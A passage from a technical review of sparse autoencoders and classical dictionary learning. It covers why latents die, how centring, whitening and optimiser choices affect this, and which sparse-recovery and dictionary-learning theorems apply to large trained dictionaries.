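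A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input stays dead until b moves towards μ. All such latents stayed dead when b was frozen. When b was trained, how long they stayed dead depended on γ. At γ of 5 or less, b covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it had covered only about 90% after 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered 50 to 70%, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead.

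The bias b moves slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient for an encoder row contains the factor y − b, which is large when the offset is large, but the gradient for b has no such factor, so the encoder rows adapt first. Second, once the live latents reconstruct the mean, the residual no longer contains it, and b loses most of the gradient that moved it towards μ. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except b, b covered 99% of the distance to μ in about 120,000 steps. In normal training at the same γ, it had covered only 87% after a million.

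Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is 160 times as long. Both autoencoders started with about 98% of latents dead. After equal training, the share had fallen to 83% for ESM3 but was still 98% for AlphaFold3.

These dynamics also explain when AuxK helps. As the live latents reduce their activations, some overshoot and become negative on every input. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled half of the recoveries in the top-k competition, and at γ = 30 they cancelled nearly all of them. AuxK gives a gradient to latents that lose the top-k competition but still have positive pre-activations, which keeps many of them above zero. For γ between about 10 and 20, this prevents most of the new deaths. But because of the ReLU in its auxiliary pass, AuxK gives no gradient to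 latents that were negative on every input from the start, and it doesn't make b learn faster. At γ of 30 or more, most of the permanently negative latents started that way, so AuxK makes little difference.

Ghost gradients did not solve the problem either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the method's exponential factor makes the gradient too small to matter. At a pre-activation of −10, the factor is about 0.00005.

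### Centring the activations

If b equals μ from the start, the shift is zero for every latent. This requires setting b only once, before training, and adds no computation later. On AlphaFold3, this centring cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, around 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centring, or about 25% with AuxK. With centring, almost none were dead at any point. A centred ESM3 dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary of 8,192.

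The choice of centre can affect how many latents are dead at the start. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely large activations pull the arithmetic mean away from typical tokens. In layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring and 89% with the arithmetic mean as the centre. None were dead with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activation vectors. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default because extreme tokens affect it much less than the mean.

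Gao and colleagues had already initialised b to the geometric median, and Anthropic's 2023 autoencoders also started from a centre of the data, but neither team showed when this was necessary. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe should have a similar effect without centring, because its initial encoder biases compensate for each latent's shift.

### The constant atom in image dictionaries

Image researchers dealt with a constant part much earlier. Patches of a photograph differ in overall brightness, which carries no information about edges or texture. For their face images, Aharon and colleagues therefore followed Olshausen and Field in reserving the first atom for brightness. This atom had the same value at every pixel, K-SVD never updated it, and the representation of every patch included it. As a result, all the other atoms kept a mean of zero across their pixels. The brightness atom is an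 exception to K-SVD's premise that all atoms are equally important, and Aharon and colleagues mention it when they suggest letting some atoms be used more often than others.

Other researchers removed brightness before learning the dictionary. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) subtracts the mean from each 64-pixel patch, which leaves 63 dimensions, and then uses ITKrM to learn 63 atoms. Mairal and colleagues report that subtracting the mean before processing and adding it back afterward denoises substantially better than working with raw patches.

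Centring an autoencoder's input serves the same purpose but requires a different average. In image patches, every pixel position has about the same average brightness, so the mean vector μ points along the constant atom, and subtracting each patch's average across its pixels also removes μ. In activations with an offset, μ points mostly along a few entries. Gao and colleagues apply the same operation to activation vectors, subtracting each vector's average across its entries. If one of 768 entries is 1,000 and the rest are near zero, that average is about 1.3, and subtracting it shortens the offset by less than 0.1%. Removing the offset requires subtracting an average over the data.

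An offset also does less damage in a pursuit algorithm than in an autoencoder. With signed weights, an atom that points away from μ is as useful as one that points towards it. The first atom selected can also remove the offset from all later comparisons, whereas in an encoder the offset affects every comparison.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Simon and colleagues found that subtracting the average reduced initial death from 96% to 73% in Evo1, a genomic model, and that about 58% of latents were still dead after training. In their lay summary for the conference, however, they write that subtracting the average eliminates death in every model they tested.

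In Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the activation variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and wⱼ is the encoder row of latent j, the variance of the latent's signal is wⱼᵀΣwⱼ. Only latents whose encoder rows align with the dominant components have large signals, and top-k selects these. Many other latents follow the same few patterns at a smaller amplitude, so they peak when the selected latents peak and are never selected themselves.

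Whitening removes this imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. With whitening, no latents were dead at initialization in any model in the study. The rotation is essential. Scaling the original entries to equal variance without it still left 49% of Evo1's latents dead, because the entries remained correlated.

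Simon and colleagues use the effective rank to decide when centring is enough. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and it equals m when m directions share the variance equally. They recommend whitening if it is below about 2% of the dimension. This rule is cautious, since eight models had a reported layer below that threshold, and in three of these layers centring alone left at most 2.3% of latents dead.

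If the loss is also computed on whitened activations, errors in directions with almost no variance count as much as errors in the main ones. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoids this problem by reversing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent by about 7%, while explained variance fell by about 5%. The paper gives no death rates, so it is unclear whether revived latents contributed to the gain. But initial death depends only on the input to the encoder, so this version should prevent it just as well.

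A gentler alternative from classical dictionary learning is to learn a low-rank component separately from the other atoms. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) extends ITKrM to do this, much as K-SVD reserved one atom for brightness.

### Low-rank attention outputs

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, alternate between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the vector that the model passes from layer to layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that attention outputs typically have an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. One exception is the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, where the residual stream had a lower effective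 rank (990) than the attention output (1,122).

The 60% is not comparable with the 2% threshold for whitening because Wang and colleagues compute the effective rank from standard deviations along each direction, while Simon and colleagues use variances. Squaring exaggerates the differences between directions, so the same activations have a lower effective rank when computed from variances.

To reduce the number of dead latents, Wang and colleagues project the initial decoder columns onto the directions with the most variance, usually the top 768 of 4,096, and copy the result into the encoder. They call this Active Subspace Initialization. For attention outputs in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and k = 50, it left four latents dead on average, compared with 55 with AuxK and about 16,000 with neither. It also gave the lowest reconstruction error. Projecting onto a random subspace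 made the results worse.

They leave open why low rank leads to dead latents. One possibility is unequal competition, as in Evo1. An offset from the mean vector may also contribute, since their biases started at zero. If the mean vector lies mostly outside the chosen subspace, projecting the encoder rows onto the subspace also removes most of the shift it causes in each latent's pre-activation. Comparing the projection with centring alone would separate the two effects.

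The method works less well with training schedules that start with many active latents and gradually reduce the number. Wang and colleagues found that the latents then drift out of the subspace before the code becomes sparse. Anthropic's later recipes use such a schedule, so the two remedies don't combine easily.

### What remains for language models

Neither an offset nor low rank fully explains the dead latents in large dictionaries for language models. Simon and colleagues were able to train an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model in their suite. Offsets silenced some latents at the start, including about a third in layer 11 of GPT-2, but the autoencoders could end up without dead latents even without centring. But the suite contains only GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, all far smaller than current language models, and the dictionaries had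 only 8,192 latents.

Gao and colleagues initialised the bias b at the geometric median, but up to 90% of the 2 million latents in their GPT-2 small dictionary were still dead. Centring therefore doesn't prevent latents from dying in a dictionary that wide, and their deaths must have another cause.

Sparsity is a strong candidate. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing:

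| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at k = 32 | Dead at k = 64 | Dead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 17% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 61% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 94% | 83% | 65% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 87% | 67% | 37% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 79% | 67% | 53% |

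The three residual streams have almost the same effective rank, but their death rates at k = 32 range from 1.4% to 61%, so rank can't explain the difference. An offset alone would not explain the effect of k either. If the TopK formula gives 61% at k = 32, it gives about 45% at k = 128, but the observed rate is 0.4%. However, the formula describes only the start of training, and a larger k may also speed up recovery.

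Strong sparsity can also kill latents that start out alive. In Simon and colleagues' experiments with a centred ReLU autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the share of dead latents rose from zero to about 80% under the strongest sparsity penalty. Too high a learning rate can also kill latents, because a single large step can push a latent below zero on every input.

The optimiser makes such steps more likely for latents that rarely fire. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Wang and colleagues used the standard decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999. When a latent has not fired for a long time, both averages are close to zero. If it then fires in one batch with gradient g, they become 0.1g and 0.001g², and the weight moves by about three times the learning rate. It keeps moving in the same direction over the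 next batches, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. A single batch therefore causes a large change in the weights of a latent for a rare feature, which may leave the latent unable to fire again.

SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages and the weights only when the gradient is not zero. When Wang and colleagues combined it with Active Subspace Initialization in a dictionary of a million latents for attention outputs, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%. Active Subspace Initialization alone left more latents dead than AuxK at this size, so the change of optimiser was important to the improvement.

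Latents that work but represent rare features can also be counted as dead. Counting dead latents before the first training step would help to separate these explanations. That count includes latents that are dead because of an offset or a low rank, but latents that die because of sparsity, the learning rate or the optimiser appear only later, as do those that have specialised in rare features.

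## Coherence and finding the right code when the dictionary is known

Keeping latents alive helps only if the encoder then activates them on the right inputs. To isolate that problem, suppose training has already found the correct dictionary and only the codes are missing. This is sparse recovery, for which signal processing has exact theorems. They all depend on how much the atoms overlap. (From here on, μ stands for coherence again.)

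### When only one sparse code fits

With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes x satisfy y = Dx. Requiring at most S non-zero weights leaves no more than one code if S < spark/2, where the spark of the dictionary D is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most S non-zeros gave the same y, their difference would have at most 2S non-zeros, and D would map it to zero. Then 2S or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible because 2S is less than the spark.

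Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and random atoms reach that maximum. Uniqueness can therefore hold for up to about d/2 active atoms. But the spark is NP-hard to compute, and it doesn't account for atoms that are nearly dependent. For example, two atoms with an inner product of 0.999 are linearly independent, but a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

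The restricted isometry property accounts for near misses. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ < 1, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every code x with at most s non-zeros. At order 2S, it guarantees that different S-sparse codes produce clearly different data vectors. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once d exceeds a multiple of S log(K/S). For a trained dictionary, finding δ is again NP-hard.

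Coherence is much easier to compute because it only compares pairs of atoms. Its weakness is that one bad pair determines the value. The Babel function μ₁(r) is the largest total overlap between one atom and r others:

μ₁(r) = max Σ |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩|, summed over r atoms i other than j.

The Babel function, the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and r others, never exceeds r times the coherence μ and is often much smaller. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) describes it as better suited than coherence to measuring how overlap between atoms affects sparse codes.

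Coherence also gives a lower bound on the spark. The matrix of inner products between any s atoms has ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. If (s − 1)μ < 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is invertible and the atoms are linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ.

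### When an algorithm finds the code

Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all codes that rebuild y exactly. Both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find the correct code whenever

S < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Elad proved this for basis pursuit in 2003, and Tropp proved it for both algorithms in 2004.

For orthogonal matching pursuit, suppose the largest weight in the code is 1. The inner product of that weight's atom with y is at least 1 − (S − 1)μ, since each of the other S − 1 atoms can subtract at most μ. For an atom outside the support, the inner product is at most Sμ. The condition makes the first number larger than the second, so the algorithm picks a correct atom. After refitting, the residual is still a combination of the same S atoms and is orthogonal to those already picked. The same argument therefore applies at each step until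 the algorithm has found all S.

For basis pursuit, any other exact code equals x + h, where Dh = 0. The other atoms must cancel the contribution of each hⱼ, and each overlaps with atom j by at most μ, so no single entry can account for more than μ/(1 + μ) of the total absolute weight of h. Under the condition, any S entries together account for less than half. Moving from x to x + h then adds more absolute weight outside the support of x than it can remove inside, so x has the smallest sum of absolute values.

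Plain thresholding, which ITKrM uses to select atoms much as a TopK encoder does, needs a stricter condition. Even the weakest correct atom must beat every wrong one while the strongest atoms interfere at full strength. If ρ is the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest, the condition becomes

S < (1 + ρ/μ)/2.

Suppose y contains atom 1 with a weight of 1 and atom 3 with a weight of 0.5. Atom 2 is absent, but its inner product with atom 1 is 0.9, and atom 3 is orthogonal to both. If the code can use two atoms, thresholding picks atoms 1 and 2, because their inner products with y are 1 and 0.9, while atom 3's is only 0.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks atom 1, subtracts its contribution, and then finds atom 3. If atom 3 only ever occurs alongside stronger atoms with close neighbours, thresholding may never select it, even though its direction is exactly right.

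### An example with 131,072 atoms

Tang and colleagues' autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B had 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions. No dictionary of this size can have a coherence below the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((K − d) / (d(K − 1))) = 0.0154.

The bound comes from the matrix of all inner products, which has K ones on its diagonal and rank at most d, so its squared entries sum to at least K²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the rest gives the formula.

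The table shows how many active atoms each result allows at this size.

| Result | Dictionary | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Unique sparse code | Largest possible spark | 2,048 |
| Basis pursuit or orthogonal matching pursuit | Coherence at the Welch bound | 33 |
| Thresholding, weights differing tenfold | Coherence at the Welch bound | 3 |
| Basis pursuit or orthogonal matching pursuit | Random atoms, coherence about 0.10 | 5 |
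| Basis pursuit or orthogonal matching pursuit | One pair with an inner product of 0.9 | 1 |
| Average case, d/ln K | Random atoms | About 350, up to constants |

If any pair of atoms has an inner product of a third or more, the coherence guarantee covers only a single active atom. The Babel function gives a less strict condition, μ₁(S) + μ₁(S − 1) < 1. If one pair has an inner product of 0.45 and all others stay near 0.0154, the guarantee covers up to four active atoms. If that pair's inner product is 0.9, the guarantee covers only one.

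### Typical inputs instead of the worst one

The worst-case results assume that all the active atoms interfere in the same direction. If the signs vary at random, most of the interference cancels. In a random dictionary, two atoms have a typical inner product of 1/√d, so S active atoms of equal weight produce interference of about √(S/d) at any other atom. The largest value across all K atoms is about √(2S ln K/d), so S can be of order d/log K before the interference exceeds a fixed fraction of an atom's own weight.

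The constant depends on the algorithm. For thresholding with equal weights, this rough calculation gives several dozen atoms in the example. Iterative methods can recover more. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, gave the true dictionary to FISTA, a fast iterative solver for a penalised version of basis pursuit, and tested it on synthetic data with 50 to 200 features. Recovery became nearly perfect at about d = 2S ln(K/S). Extrapolating this to the example gives about 345 active atoms.

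One bad pair also matters much less on typical inputs. If each input uses 64 of the 131,072 atoms and all atoms are equally common, only about 0.1% of inputs contain either member of the pair. The average-case theorems still require moderate coherence, but they apply to the dictionary once one of the two atoms is removed, and the pair can cause errors only on those few inputs.

Language models may not meet these assumptions. Latent activations are never negative, so any cancellation must come from the signs of the inner products. If many atoms share a direction, their interference adds up. Related features also tend to occur together, which makes collisions between similar atoms more common than they would be with random supports. Model activations are also not exact sums of a few atoms. Mendoza-Smith found that NIHT and CoSaMP, two recovery algorithms that usually do well on idealised data,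 reconstructed language-model activations less well than orthogonal matching pursuit.

### Overlap in trained dictionaries

Worst-case guarantees almost certainly don't hold for trained autoencoders. Anthropic found near-identical latents in large dictionaries, and these alone limit the guarantee to codes with one active atom. The nearly opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found also have a coherence close to one. They do less harm when weights can't be negative, because an input that activates one latent gives the other a negative pre-activation.

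Mendoza-Smith checked a related guarantee for autoencoders in which each decoder column has only a few non-zero entries. Recovery of the right code is certain if small groups of columns spread over enough different entries and no column concentrates its weight on too few entries. The trained dictionaries were far from meeting these conditions at every setting, but both the encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit still reconstructed the activations successfully. The guarantee is therefore too cautious for reconstruction, but the result doesn't show that either method found the right code, which is unknown.

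In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured the Babel function of dictionaries with 1,000 atoms trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Among the standard autoencoders, ReLU's atoms overlapped the most and TopK's the least. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the same team extended the comparison to four vision models and a small language model trained on children's stories. In the vision models, most pairs of atoms in standard autoencoders had inner products close to zero. One-step selection encourages this because overlapping atoms would fire on each other's inputs.

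The team's own architecture, MP-SAE, replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit. Its dictionary had more overlap between atoms than those of standard autoencoders, but the atoms MP-SAE selected together had less. The recovery theorems need low overlap within a support, but they also need atoms outside the support to be distinguishable from those inside it.

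### Why correct atoms may overlap

Atoms can overlap because the features they represent are similar. A model may represent "spaniel" and "poodle" along similar directions, since the two breeds have so much in common. Schnass's merging rule would then delete a real feature, and a penalty on overlap would push both atoms away from their true directions.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this with 20 synthetic features, comprising 11 parents and nine children. A child occurs only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. Parents are orthogonal to their children, while the researchers vary the overlap between siblings. Standard autoencoders merged children with their parents. Matryoshka autoencoders sometimes avoided this but lost the overlap between siblings. MP-SAE recovered every feature when siblings had inner products of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure,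 and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but no longer matched the overlap between siblings. However, the test involved no superposition, because the 20 features were in a 20-dimensional space. MP-SAE could also stop whenever the residual became small, while the other autoencoders had to meet a fixed average sparsity level.

Matching pursuit can handle groups of similar atoms if the groups themselves hardly overlap, as Costa and colleagues note. But unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it never revises a weight. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this distorts the code when overlapping atoms are active together. For example, if two atoms have an inner product of 0.9 and true weights of 1 and 0.8, matching pursuit picks the first atom and gives it a weight of 1.72, which includes most of the second atom's contribution. The second atom gets only 0.15. Refitting both weights together would recover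 1 and 0.8.

### The amortisation gap

The difference between an encoder's code and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap, because the computation in a single training run is shared across many coding problems. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear encoder followed by ReLU can't eliminate this gap when there are more features than dimensions, even if every sparse code is recoverable in principle.

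If an encoder recovered every code with up to two active features, latent 1 would have to output feature 1's weight whether or not feature 2 was also active. Since the pre-activation is linear, feature 2 would have to contribute zero to latent 1, and the same holds for every other pair. The map from features to pre-activations would then have to be diagonal, with rank K, but it passes through only d dimensions, so its rank can't exceed d.

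The theorem requires exact weights for every possible code, so it shows that the gap exists but not that it is large. It also doesn't rule out finding the right support, which matters more than the weights for dead latents. In a dictionary with low coherence, thresholding can select exactly the right atoms and still give them slightly wrong weights.

O'Neill and colleagues then measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between each true feature and its matched latent. With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the usual one, and optimising each code individually scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder on the codes and about 10% higher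 on the atoms. When some features were much more common than others, the ranking stayed the same, but all scores fell and sparse coding's advantage shrank.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a more expressive encoder closes the gap only if it is trained well enough.

### Wrong weights, wrong latents or wrong atoms?

Gao and colleagues re-optimised the activations of trained autoencoders but kept the set of active latents fixed. Mendoza-Smith's results suggest that this missed most of the possible improvement. In an autoencoder for Pythia-70M with seven non-zero entries per decoder column, the encoder's relative error was 0.570. Selecting all 64 latents at once and refitting their weights reduced this to 0.546. Selecting them one at a time, with a refit after each, reduced it to 0.458. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from choosing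 each latent according to the residual left by the earlier ones.

For an ordinary autoencoder on the same layer, orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the error from 0.343 to 0.270 without changing the decoder. But it was more than 10,000 times slower than the encoder, so it is practical for studying a sample of tokens, not for routine use.

Lower reconstruction error doesn't mean that the code is right. Better inference can't fix atoms that point in the wrong direction, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the dictionary is usually the larger problem. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data, froze the decoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA. In most cases, the correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. It reached about 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA learned its own dictionary on the smaller problems, and at least 0.95 when FISTA used the true dictionary.

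TopK with 100 features was an exception, and it is the case most relevant to dead latents. Its atoms were mostly right, but its encoder often activated the wrong ones. The decoder columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true features, yet only 49% of the latents that the encoder activated were correct. Using FISTA with the same decoder gave a correlation of about 0.87 with the true features.

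With 5,000 features, the TopK decoder was also wrong, and only 3% of the active latents were correct. But the training set contained only 5,000 vectors with ten active features each, so each feature occurred about ten times. Language-model autoencoders are trained on far more data per latent, except for rare features. The poor result at 5,000 features may therefore be due more to scarce data than to the size of the dictionary.

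The difference is smaller on real activations. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that used FISTA codes and a dictionary learned with FISTA averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. Because the two sparse coding methods differ in both their dictionaries and how they compute codes, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better atoms from that of better selection.

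### Putting dead latents to use without retraining them

Orthogonal matching pursuit ignores encoder rows, so it could immediately use any dead latent whose decoder column points in a useful direction.

Whether the column is useful depends on when the latent died. If the latent has never fired and no auxiliary loss such as AuxK has trained it, its column still points in its initial direction, which is usually random. Better inference is more likely to help with latents that learned something and then died, for example after one large optimiser step or because the sparsity level fell during training.

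O'Neill and colleagues provide some evidence on death rates. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, resetting unused atoms to random directions every 15,000 steps. For the third, they ran 100 steps of iterative inference per batch. The last column shows how well another language model could predict a latent's activity from a short description.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median description score |
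|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | About 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but it also had twice as many dead latents. A more powerful encoder therefore doesn't necessarily use more of the dictionary. The iterative method had no dead latents, but this means little because none of its weights were ever exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues ignored weights below 0.00001 when they counted active latents, and a fair count of dead latents would need the same cut-off.

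Costa and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are more encouraging. MP-SAE used its 1,000 atoms about equally often, whereas TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU used some very often and others rarely. But each method learned its own dictionary, so the difference may come from the atoms as well as from how the method selects them. In the experiments on vision models, training also slightly raised the pre-activation of any latent that didn't fire in a batch, so we can't tell from them whether matching pursuit prevents death by itself.

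Mendoza-Smith's experiments suggest that latents die more often when atoms are crowded together. With 200 non-zero entries per decoder column, 0.7% of latents were dead when each column used its own random set of entries, and 6.2% were dead when every column had to use one of two sets. This restriction crowds the atoms into two smaller subspaces, but it also leaves some entries of the activation vector that no atom covers, so crowding may not be the only cause. These rates come from the trained encoder, so they don't show whether orthogonal matching pursuit would have used the dead latents.

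A direct test would freeze a trained autoencoder, run orthogonal matching pursuit on new activations, and count how often it selects latents that the encoder never activates. Some selections would happen by chance, because a few of any thousands of random directions will match a residual fairly well. The test therefore needs a control in which random directions replace the dead latents' decoder columns. If the original columns reduce the error more than the random ones, training had given the dead latents useful directions, and retraining their encoder rows alone might be enough to revive them.

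## Guarantees for learning the dictionary, and why rare atoms escape them

Sparse recovery theorems assume the correct dictionary is already known. Theorems about learning the dictionary need many more assumptions. Most of these theorems require all atoms to be about equally common, so they don't cover rare atoms, which a learned dictionary is most likely to miss.

### When the data allow only one dictionary

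Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparse data can determine the generating dictionary, whatever algorithm is used to find it. They assume that every data vector is an exact sum of at most S atoms, and that two different codes of that size never give the same vector. Then, with enough varied data, any dictionary of K atoms that rebuilds every vector from at most S of them must match the generating dictionary except in the order, sign and length of its atoms.

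The proof is a counting argument. There are C(K, S) ways to choose S atoms from K. Data vectors with the same support lie in the subspace spanned by its S atoms. A competing dictionary also has only C(K, S) supports, so if each original support has S × C(K, S) vectors, at least S of those vectors must share a support in the competing dictionary. The two supports then span the same subspace. Once this is true for every support, comparing the subspaces identifies the individual atoms.

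With randomly drawn weights, S + 1 vectors per support are enough. K-SVD's synthetic test had 50 atoms and S = 3, which works out to 78,400 vectors, but Aharon and colleagues used 1,500. For 131,072 atoms with 64 active, the total is about 10²⁴⁰. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The requirement that every combination of S atoms must occur is harder to meet, because most combinations of 64 features never appear in any text.

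*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) drops the assumption that the competing dictionary has K atoms. If every combination of S features occurs with varied enough weights, no other well-conditioned dictionary can rebuild all the data with a lower sparsity level, and a smaller dictionary must at least double the sparsity level. The theorem doesn't exclude a larger dictionary that has the same sparsity level and splits features into finer ones.

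### Algorithms with a proof

Exact recovery is easiest for a basis, where K = d. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2012 method of Spielman, Wang and Wright, which recovers an invertible dictionary by solving a sequence of linear programs. If D is invertible, then X = D⁻¹Y, so each row of X is a linear combination of the rows of Y. The rows of X are very sparse, so the method searches for sparse combinations. The method does not extend to K > d, because the rows of Y span at most d dimensions. X generally has K linearly independent rows, so most of them are not combinations of the rows of Y.

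For larger dictionaries, Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm compares pairs of data vectors. Vectors that share an atom tend to have larger inner products, so the algorithm links pairs with large inner products in a graph and looks for overlapping clusters, one per atom. It works in polynomial time if the atoms have low coherence and the sparsity level is at most about √d.

The alternating methods that engineers use have only local guarantees, which assume a starting dictionary close to the right one. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, report that a 2014 theorem by Agarwal and others allows a sparsity level of about d^(1/6), and a 2015 theorem by Arora and others allows almost √d. In 4,096 dimensions, these limits are about 4 and 64 active atoms, ignoring constants. Related work, including a 2015 paper by Gribonval and others, studies the local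 and global optima of the training objective, but training may not reach the generating dictionary even if it is a local optimum.

Chatterji and Bartlett's theorem assumes typical conditions. Coherence is at most of order 1/√d. Every atom occurs with probability S/K, and every pair of atoms is equally likely to occur together. The non-zero weights are independent, average to zero and are neither too small nor too large. Each entry of the starting dictionary differs from its true value by at most a small constant divided by S. Under these conditions, each iteration on a fresh batch of data reduces the largest error by an eighth.

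The paper requires S ≥ 2 and S ≤ √d/(2000M²), where M is a bound on the weights and is larger than one. Both conditions can hold only if the dimension d exceeds 16 million, so the theorem covers no existing language model. The theorem also assumes a good starting dictionary. The conference version wrongly claimed convergence from a random start, which an erratum corrected.

Christie and colleagues prove recovery from random starts for a different algorithm. It begins with a random direction, selects the M/K data vectors that match it best (M is now the number of data vectors), and replaces the direction with their average. The initial direction is slightly closer to one atom than to the rest, so vectors containing that atom are overrepresented in the selection, and averaging them moves the direction closer to it. After three rounds, the direction has isolated the atom with high probability.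 Since each run finds one atom at random, finding all of them with 99% probability takes K(ln K + 4.6) runs, or about 2 million for 131,072 atoms.

However, the proof assumes orthogonal atoms, equal weights and data in which every support occurs exactly once. The selection step also depends on all atoms being equally frequent. With 131,072 atoms, it selects one in every 131,072 data vectors and averages the selected vectors. If an atom occurs in one vector out of 10 million, at most 1.3% of the selected vectors can contain it, so the average will mostly reflect other atoms.

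### A convergence theorem for unequal atoms

*Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) showed that frequently used atoms should overlap less with other atoms than rare ones do, because frequent atoms interfere more often. The paper's stated next goal was to prove that dictionary learning converges when atoms are not equally common. In *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, Ruetz and Schnass (2023) gave what is, to their knowledge, the first such proof. It covers the method of optimal directions and an online method closely related to K-SVD, both with thresholding as the coding step.

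In their model, each atom i is included in a support by an independent coin flip with its own probability, and only supports with exactly S of the K atoms are kept. The weights have random signs and similar magnitudes, and there is no noise. None of the coin-flip probabilities may exceed one in six, and this limit alone excludes the densest latents in language-model dictionaries.

The method of optimal directions shows why unequal rates need not spoil learning. Write Φ for the generating dictionary, X for the true codes and X̂ for the codes found by thresholding. Since Y = ΦX, the update is

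YX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹ = Φ · XX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

If thresholding finds the right supports, the random signs make products of different atoms' weights average to zero, so XX̂ᵀ and X̂X̂ᵀ are both nearly diagonal. The update therefore returns each true atom multiplied by a scalar, which scaling to unit length removes. A rare atom has smaller diagonal entries, but the update still recovers its direction, though it needs more data for the products with other atoms' weights to average out.

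The starting dictionary must meet one of two conditions. Either every learned atom is already within about 1/log K of its true atom, or the starting dictionary has low coherence and

log K × (largest |ψᵢ · φⱼ| for i ≠ j) ≲ smallest |ψₖ · φₖ|,

where φₖ is a true atom and ψₖ the learned atom meant for it. The second condition allows learned atoms that are almost orthogonal to their targets, as long as no two of them point at the same true atom. Ruetz and Schnass doubt that this separation is avoidable, because Schnass's earlier work shows how to construct low-coherence starting dictionaries that end up with duplicates and blends.

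A random start fails this test, which requires the best match to be roughly 12 times the second-best. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match between a random direction and 131,072 atoms is about 0.08, and the second-best is nearly as large.

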